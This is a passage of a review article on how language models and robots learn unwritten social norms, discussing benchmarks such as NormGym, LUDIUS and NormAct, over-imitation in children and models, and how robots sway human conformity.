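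Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of the 38 scenarios, and in 81.6% when the instructions mentioned that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant. With the same hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored only 24% in the café, went from 36.8% to 84.2%, although it also judged its own answers. The hint made little difference to GPT-5.5, and one model did worse with it.

NormGym already tells its models that there is a norm to find, so a missing hint can't explain their lower scores. A chat is easier because the whole conversation stays in view, and because a habit of giving short answers is much closer to what appears in a model's training data than a rule against moving on every third turn.

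Li and colleagues also found that Opus 5's final guesses often contained four or more rules where the community had one. Of all the rules it wrote, 43% were inventions that the norm neither stated nor implied, and another 29% repeated the instructions. For one line at the counter, it correctly worked out where to join and when to move up, but it added a compulsory route to the exit and several areas to keep out of. Joint success doesn't penalise such inventions as long as the newcomer reaches its goals. But a care-home robot that followed an invented rule, such as never crossing the carpet, might puzzle residents.

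### What a care robot would face

NormGym's sanctions are easier to learn from than any a real robot would get. Each red X appears immediately, on the right agent, and never by mistake. A resident may complain to the staff the next morning, after the robot has done many other things, or frown at a robot that has broken no rule.

In *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), language models joined simulated group chats with a hidden norm, and the other members reacted when a model broke it. The models apologised, took back what they had said or changed their tone 80.4% of the time after an open reprimand, but only 61.4% of the time after mockery. The difference gives some idea of how much clear feedback matters, though an apology counted as a success whether or not the model had understood what it had done wrong.

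The norm never changes in NormGym, so a newcomer that settles on its guess after 50 steps loses nothing if the guess is right. If a real group dropped its norm, the same newcomer would keep following it. Wynn and colleagues therefore treat norms as something an agent has to keep learning from the group's current sanctions. Testing with a frozen guess makes the scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't test whether a newcomer can adapt when a norm changes.

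The simulated community also has no disagreement about its norm. One program decides what counts as a violation, and every agent that knows the norm follows it. In a real common room, some residents might object when the robot changes the channel and others when it doesn't. The same act would then bring a frown or a smile depending on who was there, and a model built to learn a single rule might wrongly link the difference to the time of day.

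NormGym always includes an agent that openly breaks the rules. In a home where everybody complies, a robot would have to learn from compliance, the evidence these models use least, or from its own violations. A newcomer in NormGym that walks into a stationary agent pushes it into the next square, takes its place and loses 5 points. A robot that pushed a resident with a walking frame could break his hip.

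## Telling an enforced norm from a member's habit

A newcomer who watches a group sees its norms mixed with its members' habits. Suppose a nurse in the care home knocks before she enters a room and also taps the door frame. The residents expect the knock and don't care about the tap, but a robot that follows her on her rounds sees both every time. If it starts tapping too, it *over-imitates*, meaning it copies behaviour that neither the task nor the group requires. Fuse's robots, which match whatever the people around them do, would copy both the knock and the tap.

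### A discussion with a hidden entry rule

Wynn and colleagues tested whether language-model agents can separate norms from habits. Two agents running on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, discussed hard multiple-choice questions and shared a rule about wording, such as including a check mark in every message. A newcomer running on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, didn't know the rule. If its latest message obeyed the rule, it received the others' answers and reasoning. Otherwise it received only "No response."

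This refusal is a sanction that puts the newcomer at a disadvantage, because the newcomer answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning. The refusal applies to a whole message and doesn't identify what was wrong with it. The newcomer works through 50 questions, with several rounds of discussion on each. It mostly watches at first, then takes part more and more often.

Of the 48 norms, 38 come from a test of how well models follow written instructions. They include using a musical note, staying under 30 words and opening with "Great question!" The other ten use invented words. For example, a message may have to begin with "gramblix" or use "drendal" in place of "and". One of the rules that newcomers followed most often was to write at least three paragraphs, which chat models often do anyway.

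In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the norm and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Replacing its model with Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic, hardly helped. Wynn and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a separate component for learning norms in addition to memory.

However, this newcomer's instructions never mention a norm. They only tell it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others won't engage. Some models in Winiarek and colleagues' group chats did much better with a hint that there might be a norm, so a fairer baseline would give the newcomer the same hint and no extra component.

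### Four ways to edit a message

Wynn and colleagues then added a *normative module*, a second language model that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four designs:

| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Reads past discussions and makes the draft match their communication patterns |
| Infer + Edit | Writes down the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit |
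| Theory of Mind | Guesses what each member believes the rule to be, combines these guesses with its own, then edits |
| Contrastive | Compares members' messages with the newcomer's refused ones, writes down the rule, then edits |

Direct Edit did best, following the norm 61% of the time, although it never states a rule. Infer + Edit's score depended heavily on the model it used, ranging from 6% with Qwen3 8B to 12% with GPT-5 nano and 63% with Gemma 4 31B. If it writes down the wrong rule, every edit based on that rule is wrong too. Modelling other agents' beliefs helped in a small comparison on six norms with Qwen3 8B, where Theory of Mind reached 20% and Infer + Edit 2%. Making the module also guess what the members thought of the newcomer added only about one percentage point.

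The kind of norm mattered as much as the module:

| What the norm demands | Average rate of following |
|---|---|
| Add a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Put an invented word in a fixed place | about 45% |
| Reach a minimum count | 42% |
| Control the whole message, such as its length | 32% |
| Replace an ordinary word with an invented one | 30% |
| Hit an exact count, such as "true" exactly twice | 17% |

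In some of these failures, the model probably learned the rule but didn't carry it out, since a model can learn to use a word exactly twice and still miscount. Other differences are harder to explain. Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when that was the norm, though the two rules differ only in the word. The Contrastive module's instructions may also have lowered its scores. They require plain text with no special characters, which conflicts with any norm that calls for an emoji, and the module scored zero on some of those norms.

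### Copying the norm and the quirks together

For the main test, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members harmless quirks. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, while members also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" out of habit. The quirks came from the same list as the norms, so a newcomer couldn't recognise a quirk by its content and had to work out which behaviour the group enforced.

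Newcomers that followed the norm more often also copied more quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The second result is less striking than it sounds because copying any one quirk counts. A newcomer with a 60% chance of following the norm and the same chance of copying each of three quirks, all independently, would copy at least one quirk 94% of the time.

The rules the modules wrote are stronger evidence of confusion. In the lightning-bolt community, the Theory of Mind module wrote that every message must contain all four features. It also invented purposes for them, such as using the star to mark secondary points in lists. In another community, where the norm was to include a star, the Contrastive module's rule left out the star and made "velmish" compulsory.

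Copying a quirk isn't necessarily a mistake in itself. If there is a probability p that the group enforces a behaviour, a sanction costs s and the behaviour costs c, copying pays whenever

p × s > c

Adding the word "side" takes almost no effort, so a newcomer that isn't sure about it may as well use it. But an agent that understood its position as a newcomer would note that "side" was a precaution, whereas the module output it as a rule.

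Copying quirks is also less of a fault in some designs than in others. Direct Edit is instructed to match the members' patterns, with no mention of refusals, so copying quirks follows from its instructions. Infer + Edit learns only from examples in which members use the norm correctly. Theory of Mind and Contrastive, the two modules that examine the newcomer's own failures, over-imitated somewhat less but still did so.

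### Would the group have objected without it?

To tell a norm from a habit, a learner must be able to answer a question that Wynn and colleagues raise at the end of their paper: would the group have sanctioned this response without a particular behaviour? Suppose the newcomer has narrowed the rule down to the lightning bolt, the word "side", or both. If the messages are otherwise alike and the group always enforces its rule, these observations leave the following possibilities:

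| Writer | Bolt | "Side" | Reaction | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | answer | bolt, "side" or both |
| Newcomer | no | no | refusal | bolt, "side" or both |
| Member B | yes | no | answer | bolt |
| Newcomer | yes | no | answer | bolt |
| Newcomer | no | yes | refusal | bolt or both |

The Contrastive module compares messages like Member A's with refused messages that have neither feature. Even a thousand of each would not show which feature is the enforced norm and which is a habit, because the members' habits distinguish their messages from the newcomer's just as well as the norm does.

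Comparing the members with each other works better. Since every member follows the norm, a feature that is missing from Member B's messages can't be part of it. The Theory of Mind module was instructed to look for what is present in every member's response, but it still listed individual members' quirks, even though the evidence to rule them out was available.

A newcomer can also test which feature the group requires. Once the group accepts a message with all four features, the newcomer can leave out a different one each time. If the norm is one of the four, it will get three answers and one refusal, and will miss the others' reasoning in the round when it is refused. None of the modules plans such a test. A newcomer that always includes all four features keeps getting answers, so it has no reason to find out that three are unnecessary. Wynn and colleagues leave building agents that choose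 when to watch and when to take part for later work.

This test would take longer in a care home, because residents often don't object when someone breaks a norm. If they object to half of all omissions, each omission without an objection halves the odds that the behaviour is a norm, and five of them reduce the odds to less than a twentieth of their starting value. If they object to only one omission in ten, the same reduction takes 29 omissions without an objection.

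### When copying is costly

If models copy quirks only as a precaution, they should stop when copying uses up much of a message. Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave members quirks that took many words to perform. One member opened with a Shakespearean sonnet of roughly 110 words. Others broke their reasoning into at least twelve numbered steps or set it out as a historical timeline.

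Both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model Wynn and colleagues used in a module, lost more than half its performance on each. They infer that the models went on copying, because those that had copied most before had the largest drop. That is plausible, but a sonnet in front of every answer may also have made a small symbol harder to notice in the transcripts. A count of the copied sonnets would be more direct evidence of copying than the loss of performance.

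Wynn and colleagues contrast this with research on children, who also copy needless actions but can be more selective. *The Rationality of (Over)imitation* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) describes a typical experiment. An adult taps a box with a stick, which plainly does nothing, and then opens the box's door to get a reward. Children under two often skip the tapping, but older children usually copy it. If a puppet then opens the door without tapping, many of them object that it has to tap first.

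These children have inferred a norm from one adult's behaviour, as the modules do. But they also respond to cues about whether there is a norm. They copy more when the adult introduces the actions as the way a named activity is done than when the adult simply invites them to open the box. In experiments by Ben Kenward and by Keupp's group, children criticised others for leaving out the needless step in the first case but not in the second. Children also copy more when people are watching.

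In a 2016 experiment by Keupp's group, a needless action sometimes destroyed a valuable object that belonged to someone else. Children copied the action significantly less often when it did, and they criticised others less for leaving it out. They still copied it more when they had learned it as a convention, so they seem to have weighed the norm against the damage. Keupp and colleagues therefore consider "over-imitation" a misleading name for behaviour that is often reasonable.

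Norms probably don't explain all of this copying. Evans (2018) outlines another account, in which people automatically copy what they see demonstrated, even when they understand how the object works. This habit helps them learn skills whose workings they can't see, but occasionally leads them to copy unnecessary steps. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high levels of over-imitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with a demonstrator, which is hard to explain as an effort to fit in.

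Zhao (2023) found that when an adult made building a tower the explicit goal, children copied the building steps closely even though they lost a significant part of their reward by doing so. The contrast between selective children and indiscriminate models is therefore less sharp than Wynn and colleagues suggest. No child has taken part in the debate, and children who watch one demonstrator open a box can't compare that person with another member of the group.

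### The shared habit in NormGym

GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a similar problem in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which the model had passed every test and repeated the experiment after giving all the other agents a shared habit. For norms about how or when to move, the habit was leaving by the same door, and for norms about places or shared resources, it was waiting one turn after every step. Nobody was sanctioned for departing from the habit.

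The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and did worse on the two that forbade a particular door. Li and colleagues report that it never mistook the habit for the norm. But when the bottom door was forbidden, the model included the habit in its rule. It treated the others' pauses as a sign of queueing and giving way, and missed the restriction on the door.

The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a newcomer that copied the pauses would still pass. It would need about 52 steps for a 26-step route, and the limit was 100. Copying the others' choice of door was riskier, because the task in those tests named a door to leave by. Li and colleagues had also picked norms that the model already handled perfectly. Across all 50 norms, only 34% of the rules in its final guesses were even partly correct.

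Some of the difference from the debate could be due to the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models Wynn and colleagues used in their modules. Within the debate, though, better norm-following was associated with more copying, so a modestly better model might not help.

The sanctions probably matter more. A red X marks one move by one agent, while a refusal applies to a whole message with dozens of features. In NormGym, a newcomer that takes two steps in a row and gets no red X has direct evidence that pausing isn't required. It will usually get that evidence by accident on the way to the counter, because pausing slows it down. In the debate, the newcomer can't learn the same thing about a quirk, because a module adds every quirk to every message.

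The habits also differed. All the other agents in NormGym had the same habit, so a learner could identify it as a habit only from the missing sanctions, whereas comparing members was enough in the debate. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did well on what should be the harder version of the problem, but with much clearer feedback. Testing it in the debate, with the same refusals and quirks, would show how much of its success came from the model.

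## Household robots that are told the rules or already know them

The newcomers in the debate and in NormGym had to discover a rule that nobody would tell them. A care home could instead write down its rules for the robot. It might leave out the most common ones, because a language model has already learned about queueing, knocking and washing up from its training text. Li and colleagues point out that most tests of how well models handle norms measure this knowledge from training.

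### A week in a simulated house

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in charge of a household robot in a simulated home. In SONAR, a language model only worded the robot's replies, but here the model also decides what the robot does. At each turn, the model gets a 360-degree picture from the robot's head, the names of the people whose faces it can see, and what they have just said. It responds with commands such as "say", "pick up", "hand over" and "knock". Another language model plays the residents, mostly by choosing among scripted reactions.

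The test covers six simulated weeks, with 750 scored episodes. Three weeks follow ordinary households: an older married couple, an engaged couple, and two roommates. The other three focus on requests that involve several people, on safety, and on house rules. In the house-rules week, the robot lives with a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year.

The house rules stay in the model's instructions all week. One rule forbids using speakers between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. but allows a muted television with captions. If a resident asks for the news at 11:10 p.m., the robot should turn it on with captions and no sound. It fails if it plays the sound or refuses to turn on the news.

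Other facts come up only in conversation. Before each episode, a separate model reads the week's earlier conversations and stores lasting facts, each with the day it came up. The robot can search these facts with a memory tool, which returns the five closest matches and five more chosen with a preference for the latest day. In one episode, Arthur sets off to wash with a blue towel. He has said that his own towel is gray, and Margaret has said that she keeps the blue one for guests. GPT-5.6 Sol replied, "All right, Arthur," while GPT-6 Astra told him he had the guest towel.

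Where possible, the simulator does the scoring by checking, for example, who is holding the right bowl at the end. Where success depends on what the robot said, a language model compares the conversation with a list of criteria. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 46 of 50 sampled criteria. These are the shares of episodes that some of the models passed:

| Model | All six weeks | Lunar New Year rules | Several people's requests |
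|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% | 85% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% | 87% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3% | 82% | 71% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.1% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0% | 77% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9% | 78% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 (best with downloadable weights) | 69.3% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 24.3% | 37% | 13% |

The New Year week has only 100 episodes, so a gap of a few points between two models could be chance. GPT-4o scored low partly for reasons that have little to do with norms. It often wrote a reply without using the "say" command, so the residents heard nothing. The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46% of the episodes in the three ordinary households with a bare interface, and almost 80% after Kim and colleagues added better tools, memory search and fuller instructions.

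In one New Year episode, Emma has an exam in the afternoon and wants something filling. A house rule says that nobody eats seaweed soup before an exam, and Grandma has said that everyone may now share the food from the ceremony table. The robot has to bring Emma the rice cakes. Kim and colleagues describe four runs that passed and four that failed, and in all eight the robot followed the house rule and steered her away from the soup. But with Kimi K3, and with a smaller model that Kim and colleagues had trained themselves, the robot withheld the rice cakes as ceremony food, missing that Grandma had lifted that restriction. With GPT-6 Astra, it promised rice cakes but never fetched them.

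### House rules in reverse

Avoiding seaweed soup before an exam and serving elders first are well-known Korean customs, so a robot could pass some of these episodes from its training alone, without using the written rules. To check for this, Kim and colleagues reversed the relevant rule in 11 of the New Year episodes, so that the robot had to serve children before elders, for example. Models had passed under the original rule in 57 combinations of model and episode, and they also passed under the reversed rule in 56 of these. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, used two hands to give an elder something when the house rule required it, and one hand when the reversed rule required that. In the single failure, Gemini 4 Argon searched its memory so many times that it ran out of calls.

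The models evidently followed the written rule even when it contradicted a custom they had probably learned. This could help a care home with unusual rules, since one sentence may be enough to override what the robot would otherwise do. But Kim and colleagues left out 20 of the 77 combinations of seven models and 11 episodes because the model had failed the original episode, so 56 out of 57 isn't the rate at which models obey unfamiliar rules.

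The check also doesn't show that the models can learn a local rule, because their instructions included the reversed rule. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 77% of the New Year episodes when it was given the rules, but in NormGym's café it did less than half as well when it had to work out the rule as when it was told the rule.

LUDIUS could test learning if the family served children first and frowned at a robot that didn't, but the instructions didn't mention this rule. Even then, the robot could hardly learn by taking part from one episode to the next. Before each episode, Kim and colleagues give every model the same history, in which a scripted robot has always behaved correctly. A model that served Grandpa last in one episode would therefore have no record of his reaction in the next. Some episodes do require the robot to notice a pattern, such as a resident having a glass of wine after ten on several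 evenings, but that is one person's habit rather than a group norm.

### Norms that nobody mentions

A household won't write down everything it expects. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow ordinary norms that their instructions leave out. They built 550 simulated scenes from 11 everyday tasks, such as going to a trash bin across a road or mopping a floor. The robot could finish each task with or without breaking a norm. It received the task alone, the task with a broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", or the task with the rule itself.

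Without any hint, three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) achieved the goal in 67.4% of runs but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They managed both in 20.3%. The table shows how often they followed the norm as the hints became clearer:

| Norm | No hint | Broad reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 tasks | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Put the mop back after use | 0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
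| Stay out of a private bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Speak to a person in the way before taking a toy | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Use the crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |

These models surely had some idea that people put mops away, yet none of them put the mop away in 150 runs. This result may exaggerate the problem, because a run ended as soon as the model judged the task complete, and a person might also call the floor clean before putting the mop away.

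Zhao and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Pro to find out what was missing. Giving it five general norms retrieved from a collection of about 150,000 raised the rate only from 21.6% to 24.5%. Describing the relevant facts of the scene, such as a visible crosswalk, raised it to 67.1%, almost as high as stating the rule (70.4%). They conclude that noticing which facts matter is harder for the model than knowing the norms. That is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect because nobody checked whether the five norms were relevant, and some of the descriptions contained more than facts. The bedroom description, for example, included an instruction to consider whether to enter.

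Stating a rule can also make a robot worse at its task. When the models had to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation, stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%. But the share of runs in which they both complied and achieved the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the runs with the rule stated, the robot complied but failed to ask for directions.

An earlier test, *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), asked models only to judge what should be done, not to do it. Its 1,853 multiple-choice questions are about first-person videos in which norms often conflict. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the viewer has to weigh helping against staying safe. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. More than 70% of the models' errors came from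 reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% from misreading the video. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap has probably narrowed. *NoRA* (2026) had models propose their own actions for 1,420 video clips. They often suggested a plausible action but struggled to connect it to the right reasons visible in the clip.

### Which mug?

Norms also help people work out what a request means. Suppose someone in a shared kitchen asks for a mug, and there is one clean mug and two with old coffee in them. The robot should bring the clean one if the person is about to have a drink, but a dirty one if the person is washing up. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested this with written scenes, each with a task, a list of objects and an ambiguous request.

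They wrote 120 scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object that fitted the norm won or tied the vote. A program then varied these to produce 9,000 scenes, 1,000 for each of nine categories. Seven categories cover single norms, such as serving with clean items, leaving alone what somebody is using, and clearing up hazards first. The other two cover conflicts between norms, such as when a hazard and a dirty plate both need attention.

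Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 chose the expected object about 44% of the time on average. When Abrams and colleagues gave the models a list of the norms, the average rose to 70.5%, and the best model, GPT-4.1, went from 59.6% to 99.6%. The list contained the same norms they had used to define the right answers, so the near-perfect score shows that GPT-4.1 could apply a rule it had been given.

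The lower scores are harder to interpret, because people didn't agree on the answers either. Even in the 51 selected scenes, only half of their responses named the expected object alone, and another third named it together with others. On those same scenes, 11 of the models scored between 39% and 69% without the list. The models usually had to choose one object, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the results don't show that people would have done much better. A robot that is unsure which mug somebody wants could also ask, which the test doesn't allow.

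### Giving way at a crossing

Some norms concern timing more than any particular act. Two people who meet at a narrow doorway settle who goes first within a second or two, usually without speaking. Yang, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (2026), using a computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths cross. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some for every change of speed. Whoever crosses first gains 50. A collision erases both scores and deducts 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian.

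Ninety-six adults played 3,456 such games against one another. Yang and colleagues compared games with high and low combined scores and found three principles of successful coordination.

*Outcome predictability* means that both players can soon tell how the encounter will end. At each moment, a neural network estimates the probability p of each outcome: pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision. The uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities:

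h = −Σ p log₂ p

If all three outcomes are equally likely, h is 1.58. If one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, h is 0.57. In the best games h fell quickly, while in games that ended in a collision it stayed high until late.

*Value alignment* means that one player claims priority and the other yields. Yang and colleagues express each player's attitude as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), which they calculate from both players' progress and speed. Angles of 20° and 70° add up to 90°, so the players' attitudes fit together. If both players are at 30°, the sum is only 60° and they race each other. If both are at 60°, the sum is 120° and each waits for the other.

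*Advantage awareness* means the players recognise who is better placed to go first. A player who starts closer or faster usually crosses first. The vehicle also tended to go first when the two started from equal positions, because the pedestrian had more to lose in a collision.

Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into the instructions of five language models. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained a small, fast program to imitate the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When this program played against people, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with a version that had only a description of the game, and 43% higher than when two people played each other.

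The fourfold gain depends heavily on the baseline's poor score. A pair loses 250 points for one collision but earns only 150 for a perfect game, so a few extra crashes pull the average down sharply. A simpler instruction, to prioritize avoiding collisions over crossing first, achieved most of the improvement. The version with the three principles scored only 12% higher, so the simpler version also beat human pairs, by about 28%.

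Programs trained to imitate the recorded human games did worse than the program with the principles. The one trained only on the smoothest games did worse than those trained on a wider mix, probably because it had no examples of players recovering from a bad start. Yang and colleagues take these results as evidence that imitation can't uncover the norms behind the behaviour. But they found the principles in the same recordings by comparing good games with bad ones, so a program that made such comparisons might find them too.

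The researchers did the learning and gave the program general principles, which it applied to every partner without having to find out how a particular group gives way. Some of the principles would also work badly outside the game. In a care-home corridor, a resident with a walking frame has far more to lose from a collision than a robot does. A robot that applied advantage awareness as it worked in the game would treat this difference as a reason to go first.

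### Where familiar norms mislead

A model's general knowledge can be wrong for the country it works in. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guest in Japan who brings a ceramic plate decorated with four koi. The gift is offensive because the Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death. A plate with three koi would be fine. The researchers collected 3,272 pairs of pictures with this kind of contrast from 16 countries and had people from each country check them. Models had to judge whether the behaviour in each picture was culturally significant, offensive or neutral.

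The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged both pictures correctly in 25.3% of pairs, although the question named the country. Guessing would give about 11%. The countries where models did worst included India, Indonesia and Kenya. Replacing the pictures with written descriptions raised the best score only to 45.3%, so much of the difficulty was in knowing the norms. Newer models may do better, but knowing a country's norms better would still not tell them the norms particular to one home.

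Test scores may not reveal this problem when the people who set the answers share the model's assumptions. All of EgoNormia's annotators were from the United States, so a model could score well by learning American expectations. Zhao and colleagues say their norms aren't culturally universal either, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the New Year week covers only one family's customs.

A familiar norm can fail in a home because of one resident. Suppose a man in the care home drinks his tea from a stained mug that he won't let anyone wash, and everybody else respects this. When he asks for "the mug", a robot that follows the usual norm about clean dishes brings him a clean one instead. A written exception would solve the problem, but the staff may be so used to his mug that nobody thinks to mention it.

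Knowing a common norm can also slow a robot's learning when a home follows a different one. Suppose a robot watches the daily snack round in a home that serves its youngest resident first. The youngest would be served first on 95% of days under this rule, and on 20% of days by chance under the usual order. A robot that initially gave each rule a probability of 50% would give the local rule 83% after seeing the youngest served first on one day. A robot that initially gave the usual order 99% would need four such days to reach that level.

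## When robots change the norms they are learning

A robot that only watches the snack round can assume that the residents would have behaved the same way without it. Once it hands out the snacks itself, that assumption fails, because some residents adjust to what it does. The robot then learns partly from its own effect on them.

### Two robots and one student

In *Investigation of Social Influence of Group Norms on Human*, Fuse and Tokumaru put one person in a group with two robots to separate the robots' influence from that of other people. In the thesis, Fuse gives results for 14 students. The robots, Taro and Jiro, ran the dot-quiz program, and Fuse set their first answers 20 dots away from the student's so that the answers could converge. In each of five rounds, the student saw the robots' answers only after answering.

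Each student also took the quiz alone. The table compares how far answers moved between rounds in the two settings. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations:

| Change between rounds | Cohen's d, group against alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.19 | 0.0001 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

Students changed their answers much more after first seeing the robots' answers than they did when alone. These figures don't show the direction of the change, but nine of the 14 students seemed to copy a number that one of the robots had just given. Two clearly resisted, and in one of their groups the answers never converged. Fuse suggests that the larger changes before the last round came from students wanting to show some individuality, though with 14 people that rise could easily be chance.

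The spread of the three answers also fell significantly between the second round and the fifth. As in the earlier quiz, part of that fall occurred simply because the robots were programmed to adjust their answers.

The comparison is flawed because the students judged "comparatively" many dots when alone and "considerably" many in the group. People may vary more in how they use one of these words. If that explained the jump, the changes should also have been larger in the middle rounds, but they were about the same. A more serious flaw is that the students who worked alone saw only their own pictures. Showing them two other pictures, without robots, would have tested whether the robots or merely the numbers changed the students' judgments.

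Fuse wanted to know whether robots that adapt can influence people, since earlier experiments had used robots that never changed their answers. But the one clear effect came when students had seen each robot answer only once, so they couldn't yet know that the robots would adapt. The robots also adapted slowly. Each started with a learned value of about 1 for its opening number. If both other members had given the same distant number every time, that number's value would have reached only 0.58 after two rounds and 1.12 after three, so a robot couldn't jump to a distant number before its fourth answer.

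Each robot also learned from the other. Suppose Taro starts at 30 dots, the student at 50 and Jiro at 70, and the student then copies Taro. Jiro's program now registers two members at 30 and starts to move towards 30. It counts them as two separate pieces of evidence, although the student copied Taro and Taro's number came from Fuse's set-up.

After their fifth answer, the students rated how reluctant they would be to replace it with other answers. They were more reluctant to give first-round answers than fifth-round ones, and Fuse concludes that the group norm had given them a standard for a question with no right answer. But the fifth-round answers were also closer to the one they had just chosen, so they would have been easier to accept anyway.

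### Robots that don't give way

Robots can also influence adults without adapting. In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) had 30 adults play a card game with three small snowman-shaped robots. In each round, the players chose which of six drawings best fitted a word such as "irony", and could change their choice before a fourth robot, on a screen, announced the right answer. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots picked a reasonable drawing that differed from the participant's.

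The 15 participants who could see the robots' first choices switched to them in 29% of these rounds, while the 15 who couldn't see them changed their answers in 6%. Most of the first group explained that the robots, or the majority, probably knew better, and nobody gave peer pressure as a reason. In the round with the clearest drawing, nobody switched. *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, a follow-up by Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues with 63 participants, attributes conformity to peer pressure as well.

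The robots lost influence when they turned out to be wrong. Participants who had switched to the robots' answer and been right switched again in 55% of the next such rounds, compared with 29% for those who had switched and been wrong. These percentages are based on only about 26 switches, but they suggest that hearing the right answer helps protect people from a robot's mistakes. A real group lacks this safeguard because nobody in a common room announces the right answer, so residents who copy a robot's mistaken idea of the local manners may never find out that it was wrong.

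Adults resist robots when they can see the right answer for themselves. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated Asch's line test with 60 adults. Twenty answered alone, 20 with three human accomplices and 20 with three humanoid robots. When the human accomplices gave a wrong answer, participants were less accurate, and 83% of their errors matched the accomplices' answer. The robots had no detectable effect.

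Children aged seven to nine did conform. Of 43 children, 22 took the test with the robots, and they were less accurate than the others only when the robots were wrong. On those trials, 74% of their errors matched the robots' answer, compared with the roughly half expected from random errors. Vollmer and colleagues did not test children with human accomplices, so it isn't clear whether children conform less to robots than to people. They also tested nobody over 69, and most people in care homes are older than that.

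An unwritten rule is more like the card game than the line test, because a newcomer can't check it by looking. Residents who have lived together for years know their own rules, so a robot probably has the most influence on new arrivals and in situations the group hasn't faced before.

### A question that implies consent

A robot may weaken a norm just by asking a clarifying question. If somebody says "bring me the cup" and there are two cups, many dialogue programs ask which one before the robot has checked whether the request is acceptable. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) tested what happens when a robot asks such a question about an unacceptable request.

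In one experiment, 58 people watched videos of the robot Pepper in a laboratory with two computers. In one version, a man asks Pepper to knock over the computer, and Pepper asks whether he means the one on the left or the one on the right. In the other, he asks Pepper to inspect the computer, and Pepper asks the same question. Before and after watching, viewers rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to knock a computer over.

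The ratings rose about one standard deviation more among those who saw the first version. These viewers also came to think that Pepper considered the act more permissible, even though the robot had not agreed to anything or touched anything.

Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the man's request alone might have caused the change. A video in which Pepper refuses would help to separate the effect of the request from that of the reply. Viewers may also have inferred that the computers were broken or unimportant, and so changed their minds about the computers rather than the norm. A rating given minutes later also doesn't show that anyone would behave differently. Still, if a care home resident asks a robot to fetch a neighbour's letters and it replies, "The ones on the desk or in the drawer?", anyone listening may conclude that reading other people's post is acceptable there.

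### How few can overturn a convention

Experiments with language models show how a few stubborn members can change what a whole group does. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and had each pick a letter. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last few games and weren't told to agree as a group, but groups of 24 settled on a single letter.

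The researchers then added committed agents that always gave a different letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. After a few games, the models favoured some letters over others, even where they had no preference at the start. Committed agents that pushed towards a favoured letter therefore had to add little to the existing bias. With one model, the group abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

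Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of 25% from similar experiments with people. Three identical robots among nine residents would reach it. However, people in such experiments have no reason to care which name the group adopts, whereas residents care who sits in the window chair.

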